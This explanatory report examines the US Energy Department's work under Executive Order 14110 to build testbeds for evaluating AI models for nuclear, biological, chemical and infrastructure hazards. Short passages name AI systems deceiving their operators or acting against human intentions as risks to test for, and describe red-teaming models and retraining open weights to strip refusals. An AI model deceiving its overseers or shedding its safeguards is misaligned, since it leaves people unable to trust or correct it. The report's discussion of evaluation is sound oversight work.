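# The US Department of Energy's AI model evaluation testbeds under Executive Order 14110

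## What the order required of the Department of Energy

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions in the order, spread over more than 50 federal entities. One action gave the Secretary of the US Department of Energy (DOE) 270 days to plan, and as far as funding allowed to build, tools and testbeds for checking whether AI models can produce nuclear, biological or chemical hazards or endanger critical infrastructure and the energy supply. Claims of completion followed in 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

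DOE grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and it still looks after the country's nuclear weapons. That job belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress set up in 2000 as a "separately organized agency" within DOE, under the U.S. Code's *50 USC 2401*. NNSA says it also works to reduce the global danger from weapons of mass destruction and responds to nuclear and radiological emergencies. Much of DOE's technical work happens at 17 national laboratories. Contractors operate most of them under the oversight of NNSA, DOE's Office of Science and other offices, according to the American Institute of Physics' *DOE National Laboratories*. NNSA's laboratories include Los Alamos, which dates from the Manhattan Project, and Lawrence Livermore, which opened in 1952.

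### Why an order on AI turned to DOE

Nuclear secrecy is the clearest reason. The Atomic Energy Act puts information about designing and making nuclear weapons, and about producing the nuclear materials used in them, in a legal category called Restricted Data. A company therefore cannot lawfully look up whether its chatbot has described a weapon correctly, but cleared staff at the NNSA laboratories can. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, argued more broadly to a House committee in December 2023 that industry alone could not know all the relevant threats, because the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment hold much of the information (*Testimony of Helena Fu*, 2023). She added that NNSA laboratories were assessing how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear devices, and that NNSA was working with industry to analyse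 what models produce. She described this work as already in progress six weeks after Biden signed the order, which suggests that at least some of it began before the order.

DOE also operated four of the world's ten fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputers in late 2023, by Fu's count, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, then the fastest. This computing power matters more for building models than for testing them, because querying a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train it. The last reason was DOE's role as the Sector Risk Management Agency for energy, the federal agency that works with the owners of power grids, pipelines and similar assets on their security.

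DOE also wanted the role. Taylor (2023) reported in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* that in August 2023, before the order was issued, the department was asking lawmakers for a lead role in AI and its laboratories were preparing for a programme that might cost billions. Fu's testimony was part of the same campaign, and her account of DOE's unique fitness is partly advocacy, but the argument from Restricted Data is sound without it.

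### Section 4.1(b), clause by clause

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out the task in five sentences. The first gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days from the signing, until 26 July 2024, to "develop and, to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations, implement a plan" for DOE's AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds. The funding condition applies only to implementing the plan, so DOE had to write one by the deadline even if it received no new funding. How much of the plan it then had to implement depended on its budget.

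The order is less clear about how much had to exist by the deadline. The 270 days could cover implementing the plan as well as writing it, which would require finished tools, or DOE could have met the deadline by completing the plan and starting to implement it. The later sentences, which list the tools and guardrails, set no separate date. The looser reading seems more natural because nine months is very little time to write a plan and build everything in it, but the wording is not conclusive.

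The same sentence required the Secretary to coordinate with other Sector Risk Management Agencies as she saw fit. Section 4.1(b) did not require her to publish the plan or send it to anyone, so DOE could have complied in full without making anything public. By contrast, section 5.2(g)(i) required a public report from DOE on AI and the electric grid, and section 4.4(a)(i)(B) required a report from Homeland Security to the President.

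The order also required DOE to use "existing solutions where possible", an instruction that the section's final sentence repeated without the words "where possible". DOE could therefore satisfy the order with a test that a laboratory, a company or another agency had already made. That was sensible given the nine-month deadline, but it also means that an evaluation running at Livermore in 2024 did not necessarily result from the order.

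The order required the tools and testbeds to be "capable of assessing near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". It does not define the phrase or give a time horizon. In practice it must mean that a test should still measure something when the next models arrive. A set of questions that today's best model answers perfectly cannot show improvement in later models, so a test needs some tasks that every current model fails. The kind of task matters too, because a test built for a chatbot may reveal little about a later system that can also run software and order supplies. Outsiders can check whether the testbeds meet this requirement only if DOE publishes its tests or at least its scores.

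The order required the tools to cover, "at a minimum", nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats or hazards. Some of these overlap. The energy sector, for example, is part of critical infrastructure. Nonproliferation concerns the spread of nuclear weapons and materials to states or groups that lack them. A model might contribute to that spread without knowing any weapon design, for example by suggesting how to get around export controls. The list omits radiological hazards, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material, although they appear elsewhere in the order and fall within NNSA's normal work. It also omits cyberattacks, except where they threaten infrastructure, and the possibility that a model deceives the people in charge of it. DOE could also test for these omitted risks, but it did not have to.

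The tools had to evaluate the capability of AI "to generate outputs that may represent" such hazards. This is a modest requirement, which an expert could meet by grading a model's answers for dangerous content. The order did not require trials with people to test how much further a novice gets with the model than with a search engine, which is a harder and more informative question.

DOE had to do the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". The restriction makes sense for an agency that designs nuclear weapons, since a tool that draws weapons knowledge out of a model could be used for other purposes. It applied only to the work under section 4.1(b), so NNSA laboratories could continue using AI to study weapons materials, as Fu told the committee they were doing at the time.

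The same sentence also required DOE to develop "model guardrails that reduce such risks". The order does not define a guardrail, but the term usually means a measure that stops or reduces harmful output, such as a filter that monitors conversations. DOE thus had to help reduce the risks as well as measure them, though no company had to install what DOE built. Because the guardrails had to "reduce" risks, DOE still needed some evidence that they worked, which an unused prototype could not provide.

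Finally, the Secretary was to consult private AI laboratories, academia, civil society and third-party evaluators, "as appropriate", but section 4.1(b) contained no power to demand a company's model. Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report their own safety test results to the government, which is less than providing the models themselves.

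*Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), DOE's first public summary of the task, came out the day after the order was signed. It included the hazard list and the guardrails but left out the plan, the deadline, the funding condition and the clause on extrapolations.

### Three definitions

Section 3(ff) defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism" equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing of tools and technologies", including AI, to help evaluate how well they work. The word "mechanism" covers a software set-up with no building of its own. "Tools and technologies" covers both a computing system on which engineers try out new chips and an environment for testing what a model will say about nerve agents, and DOE calls both of them testbeds. Section 4.1(b) mainly concerns testing models, given the tools it lists, so a new hardware testbed is weak evidence that DOE carried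 out that section. The word "transparent" is hard to apply to a test that contains Restricted Data, because such a test can be transparent only to people with clearances.

Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It often takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation, and the testers usually act as adversaries would to draw out harmful or unforeseen behaviour.

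Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally learns without human labelling of that data, works across many contexts and contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

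Section 4.1(b) uses the general terms "AI models" and "AI systems" and does not mention red-teaming or dual-use foundation models by name. DOE could therefore choose methods other than red-teaming, and its remit included small specialised models. A model that designs proteins, for example, might have far fewer than ten billion parameters and still warrant testing for biological hazards.

### What legal force the order had

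An executive order is a written directive from the President, in this case mostly to federal agencies. It has the force of law if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. DOE therefore had to obey it. But a President cannot use an executive order to draw more money from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Congress can also refuse to fund a particular order. DOE had to pay for its testbeds from its existing budgets or persuade Congress to grant new funds.

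An executive order stays in force after the President who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it. A later President can normally revoke it with a new order, without anyone's consent. Between 1992 and 2009, for example, four successive presidents in turn issued, revoked, restored and again revoked a rule about notices on union membership.

Section 13(c) of Executive Order 14110 ruled out any right that an outside party could enforce in court, so no citizen or company could sue DOE for failing to develop a testbed. The order instead made a new White House AI Council, which included the Secretary of Energy, responsible for seeing that agencies acted on time.

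### The neighbouring duties

DOE had several other jobs under the order that are easy to confuse with this one. Section 4.1(a)(ii)(B) also concerned testbeds, but it gave the lead to the Department of Commerce, acting through its standards institute, NIST. Commerce was to develop testing environments and help ensure their availability, in coordination with DOE and the National Science Foundation, to support developers of safe AI. Fu's promise of testbeds "to support safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was closer to this provision than to section 4.1(b).

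Section 4.3(a)(i) required agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of using AI in their sectors, within 90 days and at least once a year after that, and to send the results to Homeland Security. The concern was that a grid operator's use of AI might make the grid easier to break or attack. Section 4.1(b) concerned what a model can produce, regardless of who uses it.

Section 4.4(a)(i) directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate within 180 days how AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy and the White House science office. The Department of Energy (DOE) reversed these roles in its summary, listing itself and the science office as the evaluators and Homeland Security as the agency to be consulted. The order's text takes precedence over the summary, so DOE's role was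 advisory.

Section 5.2(g) also mentions "AI testbeds". Item (iv) gave DOE 180 days to take steps to expand partnerships that would use its computers and AI testbeds "to build foundation models" for science, energy and national security, but it does not mention testing those models for hazards. Item (v) told DOE to set up an office to coordinate the development of AI and other emerging technologies across its programmes and laboratories. DOE launched that office on 12 December 2023, the day before Fu testified, as E&E News reported in *DOE launches AI office*. Neither the partnerships nor the office counts towards section 4.1(b), though the office could have helped to run the work that section required.

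### A checklist for section 4.1(b)

Each statement below is rated as met, partly met, unmet or unknowable from public sources. The last rating applies when the evidence, if any exists, is secret or unpublished.

1. By 26 July 2024 DOE had a plan for developing its AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds.
2. DOE carried out the plan as far as the law and its appropriations allowed.
3. DOE coordinated with the other Sector Risk Management Agencies that the Secretary thought relevant.
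4. DOE used existing solutions where it could.
5. DOE has at least one testbed for evaluating AI models, as distinct from computer hardware, and the testing there is rigorous, transparent and replicable.
6. The tools and testbeds can assess models somewhat more capable than those that existed when DOE built them.
7. DOE has a working tool for each of the six hazard areas: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. (Each area needs its own verdict.)
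8. DOE did this work only to guard against the threats.
9. DOE developed guardrails, and there is evidence that they reduce the risks.
10. DOE consulted private AI laboratories, academia, civil society and third-party evaluators, as appropriate.

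## The plan due in July 2024: reporting, checking and funding

On 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline, the White House announced in a fact sheet that federal agencies had reported completing every 270-day action in the order on schedule. Among other items, it said that DOE had "developed and expanded" its AI testbeds and model evaluation tools. It said DOE was using the testbeds, in coordination with other agencies, to evaluate the safety and security of AI models, especially for risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. DOE was also using them, according to the White House, to explore new AI hardware and software, including technologies that protect privacy.

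The White House published a second fact sheet on 30 October 2024, the order's first anniversary. It now reported more than a hundred completed actions across the government, all on schedule. This time the fact sheet had a single sentence on DOE's testbeds, which repeated the words "developed and expanded" and added that DOE had already used the tools to test models' risk to nuclear security.

The July announcement relayed agencies' reports about themselves, and the White House did not describe checking them. The administration also had an obvious interest in calling its own order a success. The claims may still be true, but this makes their exact content important.

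### Written, built or used

A claim that DOE completed its task could mean that it wrote a plan, built tools, or used tools on actual models. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The deadline applied most clearly to the plan, yet the White House did not mention a plan in either description of DOE's work. The only sign that it existed is the general claim that every 270-day action was complete. A web search finds no copy, but this is weak evidence that DOE never published one, since the plan could be on a departmental website under an unhelpful title. DOE was also free to keep it private. By contrast, the July fact sheet said the Department of Commerce had publicly released draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models and final frameworks on managing the risks of generative AI. The White House identified no comparable document from DOE.

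The plan would have shown what DOE intended to build for each of the six hazard areas, which existing systems it was counting, how far ahead it took "near-term extrapolations" to reach, and what it expected the work to cost. Without the plan, an outsider cannot tell whether DOE implemented it as far as its appropriations allowed. If DOE had built two tools, for example, an outsider could not tell whether it had planned six and could afford only two, or had planned only two. Either way, DOE would have met the requirement to implement its plan, though planning only two would have been a problem under the order's minimum list of hazards.

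The White House was more direct about whether DOE had built anything, but it gave little detail. "Developed and expanded" could describe new tools, additions to old ones or both, though "expanded" implies that some of the testbeds already existed. The White House did not name a tool or testbed or give a number in these passages, and it did not mention the guardrails, which the order also required. Readers could have checked the claim if the White House had given a tool's name, a short description of what it measures and the date it began working, none of which needs to reveal a secret.

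The claim that DOE used its tools is the strongest of the three, because DOE could not have used tools that did not exist. But Fu's testimony of December 2023 suggests that this use may have started before the order, so the October statement could be true even if the order did little to create the programme. The White House did not say which models DOE had tested, how many, or what it had found. It gave more detail about the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the Department of Commerce, which it said had begun testing major new models before release under agreements with two leading developers.

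The hazards listed by the White House also changed, from critical infrastructure, energy security and national security in July to only nuclear security in October. An editor may simply have picked the best example for a shorter text, or nuclear security may have been the only area in which DOE had finished tests to cite. Neither passage names biological or chemical hazards, though "national security" is broad enough to include them.

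### What the auditors looked at

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed part of the order while DOE was working on its plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that September, examined 13 of the order's more than 100 requirements. Auditors chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, had government-wide implications for managing AI or hiring AI staff, and had clear deliverables. They collected documents from the responsible agencies, interviewed officials, and rated each requirement as fully, partially or not implemented. They found that all 13 had been fully implemented.

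The 13 requirements GAO reviewed could not have included section 4.1(b), because it was due four months after GAO's cut-off, concerned a single department and appeared in a part of the order that GAO did not sample. All 13 came from sections 10 and 12, which deal with the government's own use of AI, its recruitment of AI specialists and the order's implementation. The finding that all 13 were met is therefore no evidence about DOE. It mostly shows that agencies could issue guidance, convene councils and review hiring rules on time, which is easier than building a test for weapons knowledge.

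GAO confirmed that the White House had set up its AI Council, but it did not assess how closely the council examined the agencies' reports. GAO's evidence for the 13 requirements included presidential fact sheets. A fact sheet can reasonably prove that a council exists, but it would be poor evidence that a testbed works. An audit of section 4.1(b) would therefore have needed the plan itself and probably access to classified results.

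A later GAO report identified 94 government-wide AI-related requirements in law and federal guidance as of July 2025. The Department of Energy's duty under the order was unlikely to be among them, because Trump had revoked the order six months earlier and the duty applied to only one department.

DOE's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published two relevant reports in late 2024. The more detailed one, an audit titled *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), covered only the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence and requirements in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, not those in Executive Order 14110. Between February and October 2024, the auditors read documents and questioned officials about 13 of the Act's requirements. DOE was primarily responsible for two of these and had met one, by appointing a senior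 official to oversee AI. It had missed a June 2023 deadline for a report to Congress. Most of the other requirements were waiting on the Director of National Intelligence. The auditors cited Executive Order 14110 only for its general remarks on the benefits and dangers of AI.

According to the audit, the intelligence office had worked with NNSA so that Restricted Data could be handled on accredited computer systems that host AI models. This is relevant to the testbeds because checking a model's answers against real weapons information requires a system of this kind. However, the auditors listed the work among the office's efforts to adopt AI for its own use and did not connect it with hazard testing.

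The other report was the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2024), an annual account of what the Inspector General considers the department's most serious problems. In the pages on AI, the Inspector General credited DOE with new oversight councils, a Chief AI Officer and a playbook covering more than 100 risks of using AI, but called for a comprehensive framework and a roadmap for AI across the department. The Inspector General also questioned whether DOE's decentralised culture, which dates back to the Manhattan Project, was ready for the technology. Those pages did not cover the evaluation testbeds or section 4.1(b). The criticism is still relevant because a plan under section 4.1(b) had to draw together NNSA, the Office of Science, the energy-security staff and laboratories run by different contractors, and the Inspector General's complaint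 was that DOE handled this kind of coordination badly.

A year later, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) again faulted the department for lacking an enterprise-wide framework to govern AI, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. An agency can lack such a framework and still have a good nuclear test in one laboratory, so this is not a finding against the testbeds. But none of these reviews tested the claim the White House made on 26 July 2024.

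### The budget calendar

DOE could not request money for section 4.1(b) through the regular budget process and receive it before the 270-day deadline in July 2024. Fiscal 2024 had begun on 1 October 2023, four weeks before Biden signed the order, and the administration had sent Congress its request for that year months earlier. Fiscal 2025 did not begin until two months after the deadline. Unless Congress added funds on its own initiative, the department had to pay for the plan, and for anything it built by the deadline, out of money it had requested for other purposes.

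The main civilian source of such money was the Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, which pays for much of DOE's unclassified supercomputing and computer science. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a survey of DOE's AI work in September 2024. The survey, *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024), put the programme's peak funding at about $1.1 billion, in fiscal 2023, which suggests that it got no increase in the first budget year after the order. That figure excludes some money DOE could draw on, because NNSA has a separate computing programme for nuclear weapons work. Writing test questions and having experts grade the answers would probably cost far less than $1.1 billion. DOE could have paid for some model evaluation by moving money around, but at the expense of work that Congress had funded for other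 reasons.

The White House listed new DOE spending on AI in its October fact sheet. The largest item was $68 million for AI in scientific research, to speed up scientific programming and develop energy-efficient models and hardware. Some of this went to privacy-protecting technologies. Another $13 million was for VoltAIc, which uses AI to speed up permits for energy projects. Neither description mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities.

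Officials in DOE's intelligence office told the Inspector General's auditors that the fiscal 2025 budget had been completed without the resources to implement AI fully, and that adequate funding would have to wait until at least fiscal 2026. The office had outdated computer systems, lacked staff who knew how to implement AI, and had not documented these gaps in a form that could support a budget request. The audit did not cover the people who ran the nuclear evaluations, who may have had more resources. But it does show that a mandate and a deadline did not by themselves bring money to an office that handles sensitive AI work.

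These figures do not show how much DOE requested or received specifically for model evaluation in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Finding out would require checking the budget requests and appropriations of several DOE offices, which might not list the work separately. Some of the spending may also be classified.

### FASST

DOE responded to the shortage of money by proposing a much bigger programme. On 16 July 2024, ten days before the deadline, it published a roadmap for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). *A New Frontier to Solidify Domestic Leadership with Safe, Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), DOE's announcement of the roadmap, set out the aim of building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with all 17 national laboratories. DOE would prepare the data from its scientific facilities for training AI, build more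 energy-efficient supercomputers, and use both to develop foundation models for research, for example on new battery materials, smarter electricity grids and fusion.

FASST was mainly a proposal to build AI, with evaluation as a by-product. DOE mentioned safety in one sentence near the end of the announcement, saying it would also use these capabilities to study the properties of AI systems at scale and to promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy. The announcement did not mention section 4.1(b), the six hazards or the plan due the following week, and it gave no budget.

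DOE did not need FASST to do what section 4.1(b) required. Testing a commercial chatbot does not take a new supercomputer, and a scientific model trained on data from particle accelerators may have little in common with the chatbot. There is still a reasonable argument for building and testing models together. A laboratory that trains its own large models learns how their abilities grow with scale, which helps it predict what the next generation will do, and section 4.1(b) required tools that could handle near-term advances. DOE can also study its own models more closely than a company's, since it controls the training data and can examine a model's internal workings.

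Das described FASST as central to DOE's work under both Biden's order and an earlier one by Trump. Her examples of that work were the use of AI in federal decisions, research on major societal problems, clean energy, training specialists, and managing AI in critical infrastructure. She did not include evaluating models for weapons hazards, though she discussed AI security elsewhere. In September 2024 she was still calling FASST a proposal. By the end of October DOE had also issued a request for information, which invites outside views but does not fund any work.

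### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, tried to give FASST a legal basis and a budget by introducing the *Department of Energy AI Act* in 2024. The bill's opening findings cited section 4.1(b) of the order as a reason for the programme. They described the section as tasking the Secretary "to lead development in testbeds", along with national security protections and the assessment of AI applications. But the order covered only DOE's own tools and testbeds and did not mention leading anyone else's. The bill's wording included the lead role that DOE had sought from lawmakers in August 2023.

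The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion. An authorisation sets a limit on spending, but Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation. At least eight new AI research centres at the national laboratories would have received at least $30 million a year each, or at least $240 million a year together. At least a tenth of the total, another $240 million a year, would have gone to education and training.

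The part of the bill about computing infrastructure called for DOE to develop "early-stage AI testbeds" for trying out new software, hardware and algorithms. This sounds closer to testing new technology than to testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The bill's definition of a testbed did mention AI models and their safety and security, but it left out the order's requirement that testing be rigorous, transparent and replicable.

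Hazard testing came under a separate AI risk evaluation and mitigation programme, which DOE would have run in consultation with the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. The programme had to start from a taxonomy of risks that covered at least the order's six hazards, along with radiological threats, malware, the generation of classified information, damage to public trust, and the ability of an AI system to deceive its operators or act on its own against human intentions. These additions would have filled most of the gaps in section 4.1(b).

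The bill would also have required an annual report to Congress on the progress, findings and spending of each programme, fixing another weakness of the order, which required no such report on DOE's testbeds. But the bill set minimum budgets only for the research centres and for training, not for the risk programme, so a Secretary who cared more about scientific computing could have spent very little on evaluation and still have followed the law. The programme also gave DOE no power to make companies hand over their models, and DOE was to seek partnerships with them, much as it already did.

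Congress also considered a House bill, H.R. 9671, for a cross-cutting AI research programme at DOE. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so both lapsed. DOE therefore had neither the programme nor the $12 billion when the Biden administration ended.

### Reuse and relabelling

An agency that receives a deadline without a budget will usually start by listing what it already has. This costs almost nothing and can produce a truthful progress report within weeks. A new testbed needs money, staff, security approval and often a contract, any of which can take longer than nine months. The agency therefore has an incentive to find existing systems that fit the order's wording, which was easy for DOE because the order defined a testbed broadly.

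In a single item of its July fact sheet, the White House credited DOE's testbeds with both evaluating the safety of models and exploring new hardware. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, for instance, has an AI Testbed that was contributing computing resources to a national pilot programme for researchers, according to Das. That does not show that anyone at Argonne was checking models for hazards. Das also pointed to the Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge, set up by DOE in 2023, which studies the risks of AI in areas that include cybersecurity and nuclear nonproliferation. Its purpose is much closer to that of section 4.1(b). Das presented the centre as a response to White House directives, but DOE may have set it up before Biden signed this order at the end of October 2023.

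The case for reuse is still strong. The order asked for it (Federal Register, 2023), and both the computers that can lawfully hold Restricted Data and the weapons scientists who can recognise a correct answer are hard to replace. The tests need so little computing power that a second set of machines would have added little. If NNSA already had a working nuclear test in late 2023, the best use of the next nine months was probably to improve it and run it on more models, and "expanded" would describe that accurately.

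Reusing an old system is relabelling if the system does nothing new and merely appears in a new report. An existing supercomputer became part of a model-evaluation testbed if, for example, staff installed a chemical-hazard test on it in 2024, but not if it only kept running the same scientific workloads, even if it met the order's definition of a testbed. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison of what each system could test in October 2023 and what it could test by July 2024, which the White House did not provide.

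## Where models were run: computers, security levels and access

In July 2024, the White House credited DOE with AI testbeds without naming any. DOE gave a fuller account on an undated web page, *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. The page refers to the US AI Safety Institute, a name the Commerce Department dropped in 2025, so at least part of the text predates that change.

DOE counts dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of connected computers, called nodes. DOE has systems for open science, for controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret), and for classified data. Outside researchers can apply to the host laboratory for time on some systems, while others are open only to people working on joint projects with DOE.

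DOE describes these testbeds as next-generation computing systems for research and for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing of hardware and software capabilities". This closely follows the order's definition, which has "tools and technologies" in place of "hardware and software capabilities". DOE says it has been deploying such systems for decades, so it was applying the order's term to a much older practice. DOE's key facts about the seven laboratories cover processors, memory, connections and security levels, but not testing what a model can do.

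### Systems and installation dates

Much of this hardware was in place years before the order. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State acquired an NVIDIA DGX-1, an early computer for machine learning, in September 2016, according to the laboratory's *CENATE Adds Powerful Testbed from NVIDIA* (2016). The machine went to a centre that assesses new computing technology, some of it before release, to help DOE plan its future systems.

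Lawrence Livermore in California followed in 2020. By August, technicians had connected a Cerebras chip with 1.2 trillion transistors to one of the laboratory's unclassified supercomputers (Thomas, 2020, *LLNL pairs world's largest computer chip from Cerebras with Lassen*). Two months later, the laboratory installed a machine from another start-up, SambaNova (Thomas, 2020, *AI gets a boost via LLNL, SambaNova collaboration*). Livermore has since added three more SambaNova systems and a newer Cerebras one. It now has SambaNova machines in classified, "restricted zone" and unclassified settings (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Innovative HPC Architectures*). This is the clearest public example of one laboratory running the same AI hardware at several security levels. However, the uses Livermore describes are scientific, such as fusion simulations.

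The Next Platform reported that Los Alamos, in New Mexico, joined Livermore's partnership with SambaNova. DOE also lists the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which contains NVIDIA chips. Sandia, another NNSA laboratory, specialises in neuromorphic computers, which imitate how brain cells signal to each other. Intel delivered one, Hala Point, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, on 1 February 2024, according to Sandia Lab News. Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* (2025) announced a second, built from SpiNNaker2 chips. Oak Ridge was getting a SambaNova system in November 2024, according to Converge Digest's *SambaNova AI Suite Powers Oak Ridge, Argonne and Texas Computing Centers* (2024), though that article also mistakes a Texas university centre for a DOE laboratory.

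Argonne brings the total to six laboratories with AI test hardware. DOE's seven probably include most of them, but DOE may not have counted every machine.

Hala Point reached Sandia only three months after Biden signed the order, so the order was probably not the reason for building it. The computer could still have helped justify the White House's claim that DOE had "expanded" its testbeds by July 2024. It would be a poor choice for testing a commercial chatbot, because developers do not build chatbots to run on its neuromorphic chips.

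### Argonne's AI Testbed

Argonne's collection is the best documented. It belongs to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), a supercomputing centre that serves outside scientists, and consists of accelerators, which are chips that speed up AI calculations. It started in 2020, according to Sastry and Emani's *ALCF AI Testbed* (2026). ALCF announced it in November 2021 (HPCwire, *Argonne’s ALCF Launches Its AI Testbed, Details Systems*, 2021) and opened the first two systems to outside researchers in May 2022.

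The sizes below come from a fact sheet ALCF (2024) issued in July 2024, the month of DOE's deadline. The later opening dates come from two insideHPC articles, *ALCF AI Testbed’s Graphcore System Available to Researchers* and *GroqRack System is Now Available in ALCF AI Testbed* (both 2023).

| System | Size in July 2024 | Open to outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-2 | 2 nodes, each with one very large chip | May 2022 |
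| SambaNova SN30 | 64 accelerators in 8 nodes | May 2022 (earlier SambaNova model) |
| Graphcore Bow Pod64 | 64 accelerators in 4 nodes | April 2023 |
| GroqRack | 72 accelerators in 9 nodes | 18 October 2023 |
| Habana Gaudi | 16 accelerators in 2 nodes | On the July 2024 fact sheet |

The Groq system opened 12 days before Biden signed the order, so four of the five systems did not result from it. Argonne has continued to replace machines since then. By August 2026, Sastry and Emani had dropped Habana from their list and added newer Cerebras and SambaNova models and two nodes from Tenstorrent.

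Researchers can submit proposals to ALCF year-round for time on these machines. They then adapt a program to the accelerator's software and measure how well it runs. According to ALCF, one team searching for antiviral drugs against COVID-19 on the Groq system reached 20 million predictions a second, cutting each search from days to minutes. Another team used SambaNova hardware to identify neutrino signals in detector images. Researchers using ordinary graphics chips had had to shrink such images, but this team could train on them at full resolution and reached 90.23% accuracy. Argonne staff also compared the machines on standard deep-learning tasks.

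These results help a laboratory decide what to buy, but not whether a model is dangerous. If staff run the same chatbot on a Groq machine and a SambaNova machine, with the same weights (the model's learned parameters) and settings, the answers will be much the same apart from small rounding effects. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent on one machine can therefore do so on the other. The staff will learn which machine is faster and which uses less electricity.

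To test for that, the laboratory needs a set of questions or tasks, a way to grade the answers, and a record of the exact model version tested. DOE's Mjölnir testbed, launched in April 2026 for the energy sector, has a similar purpose and lets users upload a model, attack it and measure how vulnerable it is, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

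The same computer can be used for both scientific research and hazard testing. Scientists already use Argonne's accelerators for research on large language models and on trustworthy AI, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne’s AI Testbed gives researchers access to cutting-edge AI systems for science*. Faster hardware lets testers make more attempts to break a model in the same time. Argonne could therefore have added a hazard test to its testbed without buying anything, but the uses it has described are scientific.

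### Red-teaming for other agencies

The Department of Energy (DOE) says on its testbeds page that its teams use testbeds at the national laboratories to red-team AI models, and that the results help developers, academics and policymakers understand what the models can do. DOE also says it is making testbeds and computers available to several government agencies and working with them to evaluate the risks that AI poses to public safety, the economy, society and cybersecurity, as well as risks related to weapons of mass destruction.

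This is better evidence for section 4.1(b) than any list of chips, because it connects the testbeds with tests of models. Section 5.2(g) directed DOE to expand partnerships, including with other agencies, that would use its computers and AI testbeds to build models, but section 4.1(b) did not require DOE to share its machines. DOE does not name an agency, a laboratory, a model or a result, so it is unclear whether the red-teaming took place at one laboratory or all seven, or whether it began before the order.

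The Department of Energy's later page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses the Trump administration's newer term for AI, describes testbeds as a safe way for developers to try new tools, hardware and algorithms. It lists adversarial testing separately, as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyber threats to the power grid. The work that section 4.1(b) required may therefore appear under either heading.

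### Choosing where to run a test

The simplest way to test a commercial model is to send questions to the developer's servers through its programming interface, as paying customers do. Testers need almost no hardware and can start on the day the model comes out. They also test the model with the same safeguards that apply to the public.

The developer can usually read every question and answer. A question based on Restricted Data would leak that data, and a correct answer could put weapons information on servers whose operators have no clearance. The developer might also change the model between tests, which would make results hard to replicate. When the model refuses a question, testers learn about its safeguards but not whether it could answer without them, unless the developer provides a version with the safeguards removed.

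In a secure commercial cloud, a cloud company runs the model on a network that the government has approved for sensitive or secret work. NNSA evaluated Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret cloud, and The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic* dates their collaboration in a classified environment to April 2024. Cleared staff can ask the model classified questions without the developer's ordinary employees seeing them. The laboratory does not have to buy machines, and the developer does not have to give it the model's weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. But someone has to install and approve each new version on the secret network, so the model under test may be older than the one on public sale.

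Laboratories have the most control when they run the weights on their own machines. Staff can keep one version unchanged and repeat a test months later. They can also study the model's internal workings or retrain it to remove its refusals, and no outside company sees the test questions. This is easy to arrange for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It is also the most realistic test of such a model, because a malicious user can do the same things. For a closed model, the developer has to trust the laboratory with the weights, and the laboratory becomes responsible for protecting them.

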